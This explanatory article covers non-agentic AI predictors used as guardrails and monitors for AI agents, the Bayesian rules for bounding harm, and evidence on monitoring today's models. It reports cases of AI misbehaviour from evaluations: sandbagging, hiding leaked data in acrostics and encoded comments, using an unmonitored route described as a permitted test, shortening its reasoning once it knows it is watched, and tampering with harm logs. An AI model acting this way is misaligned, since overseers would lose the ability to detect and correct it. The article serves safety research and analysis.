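# Non-agentic AI in safety: monitoring today's agents and building safer ones later

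## What is non-agentic AI, and what are its two proposed roles?

Non-agentic AI is AI that has no goals of its own and is not designed to act on the world, though it may be highly capable. The usual example is a weather model, which turns measurements into a forecast and has no preference for sunshine over rain. An AI agent chooses actions in pursuit of goals. It might write a program, run it, read the error message and try again until the program works. The leading AI companies now concentrate on building agents. Some researchers think this is a mistake, or at least that the world also needs very capable non-agentic systems.

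Non-agentic AI has two proposed roles. The nearer-term role is to check agents that other people have built. A monitor scores another AI system's actions or outputs for risk, and a guardrail is a monitor whose score can block an action or withhold an answer. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of an agent that proposes to deploy a software patch. Before anything runs, the guardrail estimates the likely benefits and harms and how uncertain they are. If the estimated risk passes a set level, called the harm threshold, the guardrail blocks the patch and the system takes a fallback action, such as asking a human. The longer-term role is to serve as the component from which developers build a new, safer kind of agent.

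Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist and Turing Award winner, has described both roles most explicitly, and he founded the non-profit LawZero in 2025 to work on them. The core of his design, Scientist AI, is a predictor, a non-agentic model that takes a question and returns a probability.

The design responds to a worry about how developers train today's systems. A language model first learns to imitate human text, and then learns by reinforcement to produce outputs that people rate highly. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) argue that either step can leave a system with goals that nobody intended, and that staying switched on and gaining resources would help it reach almost any goal. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) use the term "implicit agency" for goal-directed behaviour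 that training produced and no designer specified.

### Three properties of an agent

Economists and computer scientists usually define a rational agent as anything that acts as though it had beliefs and preferences and chose the action with the highest expected utility. Real systems only approximate this, so Bengio and colleagues use a looser definition in their 2025 paper, building on work by David Krueger and Max Tegmark. Under this definition, an agent has three properties, each to some degree.

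**Affordances** are the actions a system can take, which determine how much it can affect the world. Even a highly intelligent person with locked-in syndrome has none. Internet access gives a program many, since someone could now run an organisation entirely remotely.

A system is **goal-directed** if it has preferences about its environment, meaning that it prefers one outcome to another when all else is equal, as a chess program prefers winning to losing. The preference is arbitrary in that it could as easily have been the reverse, and the system needs some lasting internal state to keep track of which it is. The definition is fairly clear in simple cases. For example, a classifier trained by log likelihood, a score that rewards it for giving high probability to what turned out to be the case, is not goal-directed, because its objective follows from the observations alone. It acquires a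 preference if its developer counts one class twice as heavily as another.

**Intelligence** covers learning, the efficient use of memory, and the ability to reason from what one knows.

Bengio and colleagues' central claim is that an AI system needs all three properties to pose the dangers they associate with loss of control, so removing any one removes most of the risk. They assert this more than they derive it, but the reasoning is easy to reconstruct. A system with a bad goal and wide affordances but little intelligence will not find a plan that gets past its overseers. An intelligent system with a bad goal but no affordances can find a plan but has no means of carrying it out. A highly intelligent system with wide affordances but no preference among outcomes has no reason to choose a harmful output over an accurate one.

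"Most" is accurate because the paper acknowledges exceptions. Narrow systems might still collude with one another, and a person could use a system with no goals to cause harm, for instance by asking it how to build a weapon.

A harder problem is that the argument depends on how fully these properties can be removed, and they come in degrees. Removing intelligence would defeat the purpose, because Bengio and colleagues require a guardrail to be at least as capable as the system it guards. Affordances cannot fall to zero in a system that anyone uses, since people act on its answers. The argument therefore depends mostly on removing goal-directedness, which is probably the hardest of the three to check from outside. An engineer can list the actions open to a system and test what it knows, but a preference that affects behaviour only in rare circumstances may never appear in a test. The Scientist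 AI design accordingly aims to eliminate goal-directedness and also limits affordances to reporting probabilities.

### From a weather model to a coding agent

Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio for the 80,000 Hours podcast in April 2026, used the example of a weather model to explain a predictor with no goals. The weather model is an easy case because it is competent in one narrow domain, it outputs only forecasts, and its developers fitted it to measurements that its forecasts do not affect.

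A coding agent, by contrast, is clearly agentic. It uses a scaffold, which is ordinary code that calls a language model repeatedly and turns its answers into actions. The scaffold gives the model a task, runs the commands the model writes, and feeds the results back for the next step. The scaffold provides affordances and a running memory, the task provides a goal, and the model provides the intelligence.

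It is much less clear whether a language model used as a classifier is non-agentic. Suppose a company shows the model a record of what a coding agent has done and asks for the probability that the next command will do damage. The model has a great deal of knowledge, but its affordances are limited to outputting a single number. Whether it is goal-directed depends on how it was trained. Bengio and colleagues count a model trained only to match the distribution of human text as not goal-directed, but they add that the usual later training, on instructions and human ratings, typically gives it goals. Limiting the model's output to a number does not undo that training. This matters because a company would most readily build a monitor this way today.

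The same language model can be part of both the classifier and the coding agent, so agency is a property of the whole system, not only of the model. According to the 2025 account, even a model with no training after pretraining behaves as an agent if the scaffold writes a goal into each prompt, because the output is then a sample of what a human with that goal would presumably have written.

A useful monitor must also be able to predict what agents will do, including deceptive ones. In *Introducing LawZero*, Bengio argues that this doesn't make the monitor an agent, just as a psychologist can study a sociopath without acting like one. The 2026 paper states the distinction more carefully. A system can predict how agents behave and what their actions lead to without being an agent itself. It is an agent only if it chooses its predictions for the effects they will have.

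Bengio and colleagues hope to secure this through consequence-invariant training, which never rewards a predictor for the effects of its answers on the world. The predictor is trained to approximate a posterior, the probabilities that follow from prior assumptions and the data. They want it to be well calibrated, so that events it gives a 10% probability happen about one time in ten. They also call it honest in a technical sense, meaning that its answers may be wrong but are not shaped by any preference about their effects.

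### Oracles and tools

The idea of an AI that acts in the world only by answering questions is older than today's language models. Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom analysed it as "oracle AI" in *Thinking inside the box* (2012). They studied ways of controlling a superintelligent oracle whose goals might be flawed, and concluded that even this narrow form of AI presents considerable challenges. An oracle with goals could use its answers to pursue them, for example by persuading its operators to give it more freedom.

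In the same year, Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, challenged this picture in *Thoughts on the singularity institute (SI)* (Karnofsky, 2012). He argued that the institute, a research group working on how to give advanced AI safe goals, had neglected the difference between an agent and a tool. His example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one, and has no reason to trick the user into taking it. He described the tool and the agent as two short programs that both calculate which action would maximise some quantity, given a fixed set of data. The tool then explains the calculation to the user, while the agent carries out the action. In his view, a tool AI differed from a dangerous AI kept in confinement because it had no wants to restrain.

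Two objections to tool AI have lasted. In an earlier essay that Karnofsky quoted, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the institute, argued that an AI needs goals even to decide how to think, since finding a good answer among all possible answers is already a powerful search. Karnofsky thought this didn't explain why ordinary software can search and then simply show the result. The institute's later answer, *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, treated his tools as a kind of oracle that makes plans. Readers of *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, a post that reproduced this part of his essay for discussion, raised the practical objection that people can build agents out of tools and will want to, because agents have advantages in speed and capability.

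Karnofsky had partly anticipated the second role. He suggested using a tool AI to safely test any goal that someone eventually wanted to give an agent. Bengio instead plans to build the agent out of the predictor, but in both proposals the non-agentic system comes before the agent.

Software has changed since 2012. Karnofsky's case depends on programmers being able to separate the step that scores actions from the step that executes them, as they can with route planners. A neural network that plays chess may propose a move at once, using a kind of planning that it learned in training and that nobody wrote as a separate step. Scientist AI can be read as an attempt to restore the separation, in which the predictor makes the estimates and a scaffold that people can inspect makes any necessary choices. It also departs from the older work on oracles, which tried to contain a finished superintelligence,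 whereas Bengio and colleagues want to train the system so that it is unlikely to form preferences.

### Two meanings of "short term"

Bengio and his colleagues have always divided the programme into a short-term part and a long-term part, but not always at the same point.

The 2025 paper distinguishes two projects by how developers make the system. Bengio and colleagues did not know how soon agents might become powerful enough to escape control, so they adopted a strategy they call "anytime preparedness", which pursues modest and ambitious projects in parallel so that the best result so far is ready whenever the danger arrives. The modest project is a guardrail that developers make by fine-tuning an existing frontier model, or training it a little further, so that it generates explanatory hypotheses and estimates risk. The ambitious project is a predictor trained from scratch by a new method.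 Its designers expect it to give much stronger assurances because it avoids both reinforcement learning and the imitation of people. The two systems can have the same use. In the paper's section on guardrails, the new predictor replaces the fine-tuned model and does the same job better.

In the 2026 interview, Bengio described to Wiblin two uses for a non-agentic predictor. In the short term, it could improve the guardrails that companies already place around untrusted agents. The next step would be to build an agent from the same kind of predictor, which can be used to estimate how likely an action is to achieve a user's goal while also meeting a safety goal. Bengio conceded that his earlier talks had emphasized the absence of agency so much that listeners could miss this second use.

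Bengio had already named safe agents as an eventual aim when he launched LawZero. The 2025 paper lists converting a Scientist AI into an agent among the ways people might misuse it. In one passage, the paper also treats a Scientist AI as a possible starting point for better-guarded agents, but it leaves open whether a safe superintelligent agent is possible at all. By 2026, however, converting a Scientist AI into an agent with guardrails was the next item in the research programme.

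The two divisions are easy to confuse because the word "guardrail" appears in both. A fine-tuned guardrail and one trained from scratch would look alike to the company that installed them, since each takes in a proposed action and returns a risk estimate, but the reasons for trusting that estimate differ. According to the summary of the Wiblin interview, fine-tuning gives up the mathematical guarantees that LawZero claims for training from scratch. However, it could show fairly quickly whether a model can become more honest without losing ability.

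Crossing the two divisions gives four combinations. One of them, an agent made from an existing model, is what companies sell today. The remaining three are the stages of the programme, and each depends on a different condition:

1. **A monitor made from an existing model.** This works if its scores separate harmful actions from harmless ones reliably enough to act on, with few enough false alarms that people leave it switched on, even when the agent it watches is trying to get past it.
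2. **A monitor that is a newly trained predictor.** This works if the new training method yields calibrated probabilities that no hidden goal has bent, in a model at least as capable as the agents it has to judge.
3. **An agent built from that predictor.** This works if the predictor's estimates stay trustworthy when a scaffold uses them to choose actions, and if the resulting agent is useful enough for people to prefer it to the agents they already have.

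An agent at stage 3 is built from the stage 2 predictor, so it inherits any fault in that predictor. Stage 2 does not depend on stage 1 in this way. A fine-tuned monitor could fail while the new training method succeeds, or the other way round.

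## How would a predictor stop an agent's harmful action?

A guardrail checks an action after an agent proposes it and before it takes effect. Suppose a coding agent proposes to install the software patch from earlier for an online shop. The scaffold holds the command and writes a description that includes the text of the patch, the state of the servers and what the agent has done so far. It then adds a statement about harm that will turn out true or false, such as "if the shop installs this patch now, customer data will leak within a month". The predictor returns the probability that the statement is true, given the description. The scaffold compares that probability with the harm threshold, then either runs the command or takes the fallback action.

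In their 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues suggest that the system could fall back on a simpler AI, guaranteed to stay within narrower bounds, instead of a human. They also want the guardrail to check the question it is given. If the description in the question contradicts itself, the probability of harm is undefined, because calculating it means dividing zero by zero. Any answer would then be as correct as any other, so the guardrail should reject the proposal. They would also have it reject proposals whose descriptions are merely very improbable, since a capable agent might use them as loopholes.

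None of these steps requires the predictor to have a goal. Whether the patch will cause a leak is a question of fact, and a good forecast doesn't depend on whether the person reading it wants a leak. The preference for avoiding leaks enters only when the scaffold compares the forecast with the threshold, in a line of code that anyone can read. Raising the threshold from 0.03 to 0.3 would let more actions through without changing any predictions. In 2026, Bengio and colleagues acknowledged that a predictor combined with a guardrail responds to consequences, but they deliberately put that response in the scaffold as an explicit safety rule.

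A preference inside the predictor would make the check worse, because it could distort the predictor's estimate of the risk. A predictor that wanted to prevent leaks could exaggerate the danger of a patch, and one that wanted the agent to succeed could understate it.

### The average and the worst plausible theory

The evidence about a patch usually fits more than one explanation. Suppose that three theories remain, with invented numbers:

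- The patch does what its description claims. This theory has a weight of 0.90, and under it the probability of a leak is 0.001.
- The patch contains a bug that exposes data under heavy load. This theory has a weight of 0.08 and a leak probability of 0.05.
- The agent has hidden a back door in the patch. This theory has a weight of 0.02 and a leak probability of 0.9.

The weights are the posterior probabilities of the theories. The obvious estimate of the risk is the weighted average, 0.90 × 0.001 + 0.08 × 0.05 + 0.02 × 0.9, or about 0.023. With a threshold of 0.03, the guardrail approves the patch. If the weights are right, this is a fair estimate, and whoever chose 0.03 accepted that much risk. But almost four fifths of the average comes from the back door theory, and if that theory is true, the guardrail has approved an action with a 90% chance of leading to a leak.

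In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) looked for a more cautious estimate, at least as high as the probability of harm under the true theory, even though nobody knows which theory is true. They compare the problem to a committee of wise people whose theories fit the data equally well, but only one of whom is right. A majority vote can overrule that member, whereas the highest estimate of harm that any member gives will always be at least as high as the correct member's.

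For any action, one can invent a theory, however implausible, in which it ends in disaster, so a usable rule has to consider how plausible each theory is. Bengio and colleagues prove results for two such rules, one for independent data and one for dependent data.

With **independent data**, each observation is a separate draw from the same unchanging process. The rule multiplies each theory's weight by its probability of harm and selects the theory with the largest product. It then uses that theory's probability of harm alone as the risk estimate. For the patch, the products are 0.0009, 0.004 and 0.018. The back door theory has the largest, so the rule estimates the risk at 0.9 and blocks the patch.

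Bengio and colleagues prove that, after some finite number of observations, this estimate is never lower than the true theory's probability of harm. The argument is short. With enough independent data, the true theory T ends up with more weight than any other. Let S be the theory that the rule selects, and write w for a theory's weight and h for its probability of harm. Then:

w(T) × h(S) ≥ w(S) × h(S) ≥ w(T) × h(T)

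The first step holds because T has at least as much weight as S, and the second because S has the largest product. Dividing by w(T) gives h(S) ≥ h(T).

The proof assumes that the true theory is on the list and starts with a weight above zero, that no two theories are the same, and that the list is countable, meaning its members could be numbered. An operator can't tell from the proof how many observations are enough. In the patch example, if the back door theory is true, its weight of only 0.02 shows that there haven't been enough yet. The rule still blocks the patch, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this.

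**Dependent data.** An agent's observations are rarely independent, because its earlier actions affect what it sees. The true theory may then never gain the most weight, but Bengio and colleagues show that its weight is unlikely to fall far below its starting value. For any small number δ, the probability that the weight ever falls below δ times its starting value is at most δ. For example, if it starts at 0.1, there is at most a 5% chance that it ever falls below 0.005. They explain this by treating the inverse of the weight as a stock price that nobody can expect to profit from. If such a price had more than a one in twenty chance of ever rising twentyfold, buying the stock and selling it at that point would be profitable on average.

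The second rule therefore keeps every theory that is plausible enough and uses the highest probability of harm among them. It ranks the theories by weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of itself and all the theories ranked above it. If α is smaller than δ times the true theory's starting weight, then with probability at least 1 − δ the rule keeps the true theory at every step, so the estimate is never too low.

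For the patch, the first theory always stays. The second stays if α is at most about 0.082 (0.08 / 0.98), and the third stays if α is at most 0.02.

| Plausibility cut-off α | Theories kept | Estimated risk | Decision at a threshold of 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.02 | All three | 0.9 | Block |
| Above 0.02, up to about 0.082 | Harmless patch, bug | 0.05 | Block |
| Above about 0.082 | Harmless patch | 0.001 | Allow |

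A cut-off of 0.05 excludes the back door from consideration, so the patch is blocked only because of the possible bug. If the harm threshold were 0.1 instead of 0.03, the same cut-off would let the patch through.

The cut-off α also has to be very small for the guarantee to apply. With α at 0.02, a 95% guarantee requires the true theory to have started with a weight above 0.4, which is very high for a theory about the real world. In Bengio and colleagues' 2025 design, a theory's starting weight halves with every extra bit of information needed to state it. A theory that takes 100 bits would start at about 10⁻³⁰, and α would have to be smaller still. With a cut-off that low, the set of theories would probably include a strange one in which installing the patch is a disaster, so the guardrail would block almost everything.

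Bengio and colleagues also prove a weaker bound that needs no cut-off. The bound is the largest product of weight and harm, divided by the product of δ and the true theory's starting weight. If δ is 0.05 and the starting weight was 0.1, the upper limit for the patch is 0.018 / 0.005 = 3.6, which is useless because no probability exceeds 1.

The 2024 paper lists excessive caution first among its open problems, since a simple theory might fit any amount of data and still treat harmless actions as harmful. A possible remedy is a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour. Computation is another problem, because applying the rule means finding the worst plausible theory while the agent waits, and working out which theories are plausible enough is much harder than estimating their weights. Bengio and colleagues hope to train neural networks to do most of this computation in advance. But the proofs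 assume exact weights, and a network only approximates them. An agent could also learn to propose actions whose risk the network underestimates.

### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested both rules in a simulated game, a version of the "bandit" problem, in which a player repeatedly chooses among slot machine arms with unknown payouts. The agent has ten arms and at most 25 turns. Each arm has a list of ten zeros and ones, and a hidden list of the same length determines the payouts. The more ones an arm's list shares with the hidden list, the more the arm pays on average, so each payout gives the agent evidence about the hidden list. The agent treats each of the 1,024 possible hidden lists as a theory and starts by giving them all equal weight.

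If a payout exceeds a certain limit, the bandit explodes and the episode ends. The limit is roughly the average payout expected from the best arm, so the most rewarding arms tend to be the most dangerous. Bengio and colleagues designed the game this way to imitate situations where something a user wants, such as profit, conflicts with safety.

The experiment compared four guardrails, each of which blocked any arm whose estimated chance of an explosion was above the threshold. Two used the cautious rules, one used the plain average, and one was given the true hidden list. The results are averages over 10,000 episodes.

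The cheating guardrail almost eliminated explosions at low thresholds but allowed many at a threshold of 0.1. Perfect knowledge of the risk does not help if the threshold is too high, since an agent that takes a 10% risk on each of 25 turns has a 93% chance of an explosion. The averaging guardrail prevented all explosions at low thresholds but allowed many at higher ones, and the agent generally earned less with it than with the cheating guardrail.

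The performance of the rule with a plausibility cut-off depended heavily on α. With α near zero, it blocked almost every arm, so there were few explosions and little reward. With α near one, it blocked very little and explosions were frequent. At values in between, it did slightly better or slightly worse than the plain average. The rule for independent data was about as cautious as the cut-off rule with a low α, although the game violates the independent-data rule's assumptions.

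Another test measured how often the cut-off rule's estimate was at least as high as the true explosion risk. Since each theory starts with a probability of 1/1,024, the theorem gives no guarantee in this game unless α is below about 0.001. With larger values, the estimates were high enough far more often than the theorem guarantees. But for arms with a true risk of 0.5, a large α usually gave an estimate that was too low. The overall rate was good because of the less dangerous arms, where an error matters less.

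The game is also an easy case, because the true theory is always on the list and a computer can check all 1,024 theories. Even so, the cut-off rule had no clear advantage over plain averaging except where it gave up most of the reward. The experiment is good evidence that α controls a trade-off between safety and usefulness, but it gives no evidence that a cautious guardrail can remain useful in a more complex world.

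### Comparing release with withholding

In 2026, Bengio and colleagues proposed a rule for when to withhold an answer. The predictor estimates the probability of harm if the system releases the answer and if it withholds it. If releasing the answer would raise the log-odds of harm by at least a set amount, the system returns "no prediction" instead. The log-odds of a probability p are the natural logarithm of p / (1 − p).

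Suppose the probability of harm is 0.004 if the system releases an answer and 0.001 if it does not. The log-odds are about −5.52 and −6.91, so releasing the answer raises them by about 1.39, roughly quadrupling the odds. A limit of 1 on this increase would block the answer, and a limit of 2 would allow it.

Both estimates treat the choice as an intervention in which the system releases or withholds this one answer and everything else about how it decides stays the same. The difference between them therefore measures the harm the answer would cause and excludes harm that would have happened anyway.

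This rule uses the predictor's average over theories rather than the worst plausible theory, but it can still be stricter than a fixed threshold. If the shop's risk of a leak is 0.001 without the patch and averages 0.023 with it, the rise is about 3.15. A limit of 2 would block the patch, which a fixed threshold of 0.03 allowed. Bengio and colleagues would set the limit conservatively to allow for errors in the estimates.

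The rule allows only very small increases in risk when the starting risk is low. A limit of 1 on the rise in log-odds would block an answer that raises the risk from one in a million to four in a million, because the log-odds rise by 1.39, even though the answer adds only three in a million to the risk. The same limit would allow an increase from 50% to 60%, which raises the log-odds by only 0.41. The rule is therefore better suited to rare catastrophes, where a fourfold increase matters, than to common harms.

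### Many safe steps can make an unsafe whole

The rules so far judge one action at a time, so they can miss risk that builds up over many actions. Suppose every action an agent takes has a 0.1% risk of harm, well below most thresholds people would choose. Over 1,000 independent actions, the chance of at least one harm is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. Keeping the total below 1% would require a risk per action of at most about one in 100,000.

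Real actions are rarely independent, which can make the total risk lower or higher. If the 0.1% reflects doubt about a single fact, such as whether a software library is safe, all 1,000 actions share that doubt and the total could stay close to 0.1%. The total could be higher if an agent divides a harmful plan into steps that each look innocent in order to get past the guardrail. The predictor has a better chance of noticing this if the description includes the earlier steps, which the 2026 rule permits but does not require.

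Bengio and colleagues therefore set a second limit for the whole deployment. They take the log-odds of harm over the full period with the guardrail running and subtract the log-odds for a system that always withholds its answers. The difference must not exceed a maximum the designers choose. A predictor that exceeds this limit counts as dangerous, and the paper's main theorem is about how rarely training would produce one.

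A system can meet the limit on each answer and still exceed the overall limit. Bengio and colleagues say this is true even of an ideal predictor that matches the posterior exactly. They treat the overall limit as a separate condition that developers must check, or assume, for each harm and each deployment.

A risk budget could connect the two limits by dividing the total allowance among individual answers. In the simplest case, each answer raises the risk from the level the previous answers left, and nothing else changes in the meantime, so the rises add up. A total allowance of 2, which permits the odds of harm to grow about sevenfold, would then give each of 1,000 answers an equal rise of 0.002. Alternatively, the system could keep a running account, so that a risky but valuable answer uses more of the allowance and leaves less for later answers. Real deployments are more complicated, and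 developers would first have to show how the effects of single answers combine. Bengio and colleagues leave this to future work, along with the question of when the account should reset.

### Who decides what counts as harm?

All of these rules need a definition of harm. In the 2026 paper, harm is a yes-or-no event that the designers choose and can describe in ordinary language. Bengio and colleagues say humans should make this choice because it depends on values. Their examples include a system that reduces people's ability to inspect it, retrain it or shut it down, and a mental health chatbot that severely harms some number of users who were healthy at the start.

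They concede that a definition of harm that could withstand a powerful optimiser would arguably solve the whole alignment problem, but argue that the definition doesn't have to be perfect because it affects only the guardrail and their analysis of the system. This is a fair point about their theorem, which applies to whatever event the designers name. It is less reassuring for a company that relies on the guardrail, because an agent can still cause any harm the definition leaves out.

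Ordinary language is also ambiguous. A rule against "leaking customer data" might or might not cover sending it to a contractor. The 2025 design therefore weights different interpretations, much as it weights theories. Bengio and colleagues describe two ways of using these weights. In one passage, the system averages the probability of harm over all plausible interpretations. In their description of the guardrail, the predictor estimates the probability that an action violates at least one plausible interpretation, which is a stricter test. If sending data to a contractor counts as a leak under only one unlikely interpretation, that interpretation hardly affects the average, but it could be enough to block the action under the stricter test.

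An agent can also weaken the guardrail by tampering with the records of past harm. Suppose that the shop learns about leaks from an incident log. While the log works, the evidence fits two theories equally well. The first is that harm means "data leaked", and the second is that harm means "the log recorded a leak". If an agent disables the log, new evidence starts to favour the second theory, under which a hidden leak is harmless. Bengio and colleagues show in the 2024 paper that, with a small enough plausibility cut-off, both theories will very probably remain in the set until the log first fails. If the first theory also counts tampering with the log as harm, the guardrail has a chance to stop the first attempt.

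### When doing nothing is dangerous

The 2026 rule assumes that withholding an answer is the cautious choice. This is reasonable for a system that only answers questions, if nothing happens when it stays silent. It was also true of the exploding bandit, where an episode ended if the guardrail rejected every arm. But a self-driving car halfway through overtaking a lorry cannot safely stop choosing actions. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that a guardrail on actions needs "a conservative default action or policy", and that the threshold needs separate analysis where abstaining is risky.

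Comparing the two options helps in some of these cases. Suppose attackers are exploiting the hole that the shop's patch would close, and the risk of a leak is 0.05 without the patch and 0.004 with it. The comparison favours installing the patch, but a guardrail with a fixed threshold of 0.003 would block it and leave the shop with the 0.05 risk.

The comparison is less helpful when both options are bad. If the risk is 0.20 with the patch and 0.15 without it, the log-odds rise by only 0.35, and a limit of 1 would allow the patch. An engineer might see that taking the shop offline for an hour would be safer than either, but the rule compares only the options it is given. Designers therefore have to pick a fallback for each kind of task and check that it works in time. Asking a human is a safe fallback for a patch that can wait until morning, but not for a car that has to brake within a second.

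## What must a monitor show, and how far do today's monitors show it?

A guardrail's blocking rule is useful only if the monitor's risk estimates are good. Most monitors today are language models used as classifiers, which return only a verdict or a severity grade. But they may keep unwanted tendencies from training, such as giving the verdict their readers want. According to the summary of Bengio's interview with Wiblin, he thinks such monitors could themselves be deceptive.

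OpenAI runs such a monitor on the coding agents its own staff use. AI News' *OpenAI uses GPT-5.4 to monitor AI agents revealing misalignment risks* describes how OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Thinking model reads the full record of each session, including the user's messages, the agent's commands and their results, and the agent's chain of thought (the text a model writes while working out what to do). GPT-5.4 then judges whether the agent followed the user's intent and the company's security rules. In September 2026, OpenAI began monitoring customers' use of its new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, in a similar way.

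### How many alarms are real?

Harmful actions are rare, so even a monitor with low error rates can raise far more false alarms than real ones. Suppose agents take a million actions, of which 100 are harmful. The monitor catches 95% of the harmful actions and wrongly flags 0.5% of the harmless ones. It raises 95 real alarms and about 5,000 false ones, so only about 1 alarm in 54 is real.

An alarm multiplies the odds that an action is harmful by the detection rate divided by the false-alarm rate, which here is 95% / 0.5%, or 190. The odds started at about 1 to 10,000, so after an alarm they are about 1 to 53. Even if the monitor caught all 100 harmful actions, only 1 alarm in 51 would be real. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.05% would help much more, making about 1 alarm in 6 real.

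If each alarm took a person ten minutes to review, the original monitor would create about 850 hours of work. If the monitor were a guardrail, each false alarm would also stop an agent that was doing nothing wrong, and users would soon have a reason to switch the monitor off.

A company can reduce the load by having another monitor recheck each alarm. If the recheck confirms 95% of the real alarms and only 5% of the false ones, about 90 real alarms and 250 false ones remain, so more than one in four is real. This assumes the two monitors' mistakes are independent.

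The available figures on live monitoring show how often a monitor raises alarms more clearly than how much harm it detects. *OpenAI Deploys GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents for Misalignment Risks* (Ellis, 2026) reports that OpenAI's internal monitor analysed tens of millions of coding sessions in the five months to March 2026. No session triggered the highest alert level. About 1,000 triggered a moderate alert that called for human review, and many of those came from staff deliberately testing the system. That is at most one such alert in 10,000 sessions, few enough for people to review realistically. But a count of alarms doesn't include the harmful sessions that the monitor missed. OpenAI also ran a test exercise, but according to IT Brief Australia, it was easier for the monitor than real use in several respects.

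OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives more detailed numbers. OpenAI took 54,218 past coding tasks and had Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, redo the final turn of each, with another model simulating their tools' responses. The monitor graded the results from 0 to 4. Grade 3 covers behaviour that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking.

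Astra received 34 flags at grade 3 or above, and Sol received 73. The monitor gave grade 1 or 2 to 13.6% of Astra's tasks. A guardrail that blocked at grade 3 would have interrupted about one task in 1,600, and one that blocked at grade 1 about one in seven.

OpenAI presents the fall from 73 flags for Sol to 34 for Astra as evidence that Astra behaves better. This may be right, but the comparison measures bad behaviour only by the monitor's grades, and OpenAI also found Astra harder to monitor, so some of the fall could come from missed cases. Missed cases would explain all of it only if the monitor missed more than half of the behaviour in Astra that it would have caught in Sol.

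### What the agent's reasoning reveals

In *Monitoring Monitorability*, Guan and colleagues (2025) designed tests of how much a monitor can learn from an agent's chain of thought. In some tests, they add a hint to a task and ask the monitor whether the hint changed the agent's answer. In others, the agent can cheat on a coding task, and the monitor has to work out whether it cheated. Monitors that read the chain of thought did better than monitors that saw only the agent's actions. Guan and colleagues warn that new training methods or larger models could remove this advantage.

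The tests use a score called g-mean², which in its basic form multiplies the share of bad cases the monitor catches by the share of good cases it clears. The score is a reasonable way to compare models, but it doesn't reflect how rare harmful actions are. The monitor in the example scores about 0.95. If it wrongly flagged 5% of harmless actions instead of 0.5%, it would still score about 0.90, but only about 1 in 530 alarms would be real.

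When OpenAI ran these tests on Astra, with Sol as the monitor, Astra's reasoning revealed less than Sol's at most lengths, mainly because Astra wrote shorter chains of thought and more often wrote almost nothing. A monitor that read both the reasoning and the actions also did worse on Astra at most lengths. A monitor that read only the actions did better on Astra, but not always because Astra was more open. In one test, both models leaked the same confidential figures, but Sol often hid them in acrostics and image captions, while Astra usually put them in encoded comments that were easy to notice.

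OpenAI also told Astra to misbehave, hid the instruction from the monitor, and checked whether the monitor noticed:

| What OpenAI told Astra to do | Monitor that reads only the reasoning | Monitor that reads the reasoning and the actions |
|---|---|---|
| Attack a decoy server | Catches every successful attack | Catches every successful attack |
| Attack the decoy, after a message that a monitor reads its reasoning | Catches substantially fewer | Catches every successful attack |
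| Secretly sabotage a copy of OpenAI's systems during a normal coding task | Misses far more than it does with Sol | Misses almost nothing if set to catch as much as possible; the production system sometimes fails to page the security team |
| Secretly give wrong answers to a test of dangerous knowledge | Catches under 11% | The production system's first layer catches almost nothing |
| Secretly do coding tasks badly | Catches nothing | The production system's first layer catches 2.1% |

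The monitor does well when the action itself is incriminating, such as an attack on a server. It does badly when the agent underperforms on purpose (sandbagging), because a deliberately wrong answer looks like a mistake. Even when OpenAI didn't tell Astra to hide the sandbagging, the first layer caught less than half of the deliberately bad coding and almost none of the intentionally wrong answers.

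The near-perfect result on sabotage shows that a monitor can detect it, but not that it can do so at a tolerable false-alarm rate. OpenAI used that monitor to find out whether any reasonable monitor could notice the sabotage, with little concern for false alarms. The production system has to prioritise its alarms, and Astra sometimes avoided triggering a top-priority alarm. In one example, Astra sent requests to a model through an unmonitored route and described the change as a permitted test. A specialised monitor with access to everything did not flag it.

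These tests measure what Astra can do when told to, and OpenAI reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to break security rules without being told to. The decoy test is a partial exception. OpenAI told Astra to attack the server and mentioned the monitor without asking Astra to evade it, but Astra still wrote much less reasoning. Transformer quotes Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring at OpenAI, as saying he was "very worried" that Astra was sandbagging on safety tasks, though this is an informed opinion rather than a measurement.

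Astra can also control its reasoning much better than earlier models. OpenAI asked models to follow odd rules in their chain of thought, such as alternating capital and lowercase letters, while solving a problem. When the chain of thought was about 1,000 tokens (word fragments) long, Astra succeeded 60.9% of the time, Sol 16.1%, and the older GPT-5.5 Thinking 1.7%.

In a related test, the UK's AI Security Institute measured how hard a mathematics problem a model can solve without writing any reasoning. It rated difficulty by how long a problem takes a person, and estimated that Astra can solve 30.9-minute problems and Sol 3.6-minute problems. The institute cautions that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training, and that the test didn't cover whether Astra evades monitors in practice.

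Astra still could not hide long reasoning from a monitor with full access. OpenAI gave it mathematics problems that it could solve only with a long chain of thought and told it to solve them secretly while doing a programming task. The monitor detected this every time. Evasion is therefore mainly a risk for harmful tasks that need little written reasoning, but the institute's result suggests that more tasks now fall into that group.

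OpenAI expects that if future models show similar declines, it will soon have much less confidence in its current monitors. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes the stronger prediction that within a year chain-of-thought monitoring will very probably be unable to do its present job.

Several safety experts told Fortune (2026) that they worried about Astra's "looped" architecture, which passes data through the same layers repeatedly. They were less concerned about Astra itself than about other companies copying and extending the method until nobody could read a model's reasoning. OpenAI says it is quite confident that the architecture did not cause Astra's greater control over its chain of thought, but it is still investigating the cause.

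### Calibration on rare, severe harms

A harm threshold of 3% is meaningful only if harm occurs in about 3% of the cases to which the monitor assigns that probability. OpenAI's grades from 0 to 4 rank cases by severity but are not probabilities. A company can still choose a grade at which to block, but it can't tell from the grade alone how much risk it is accepting.

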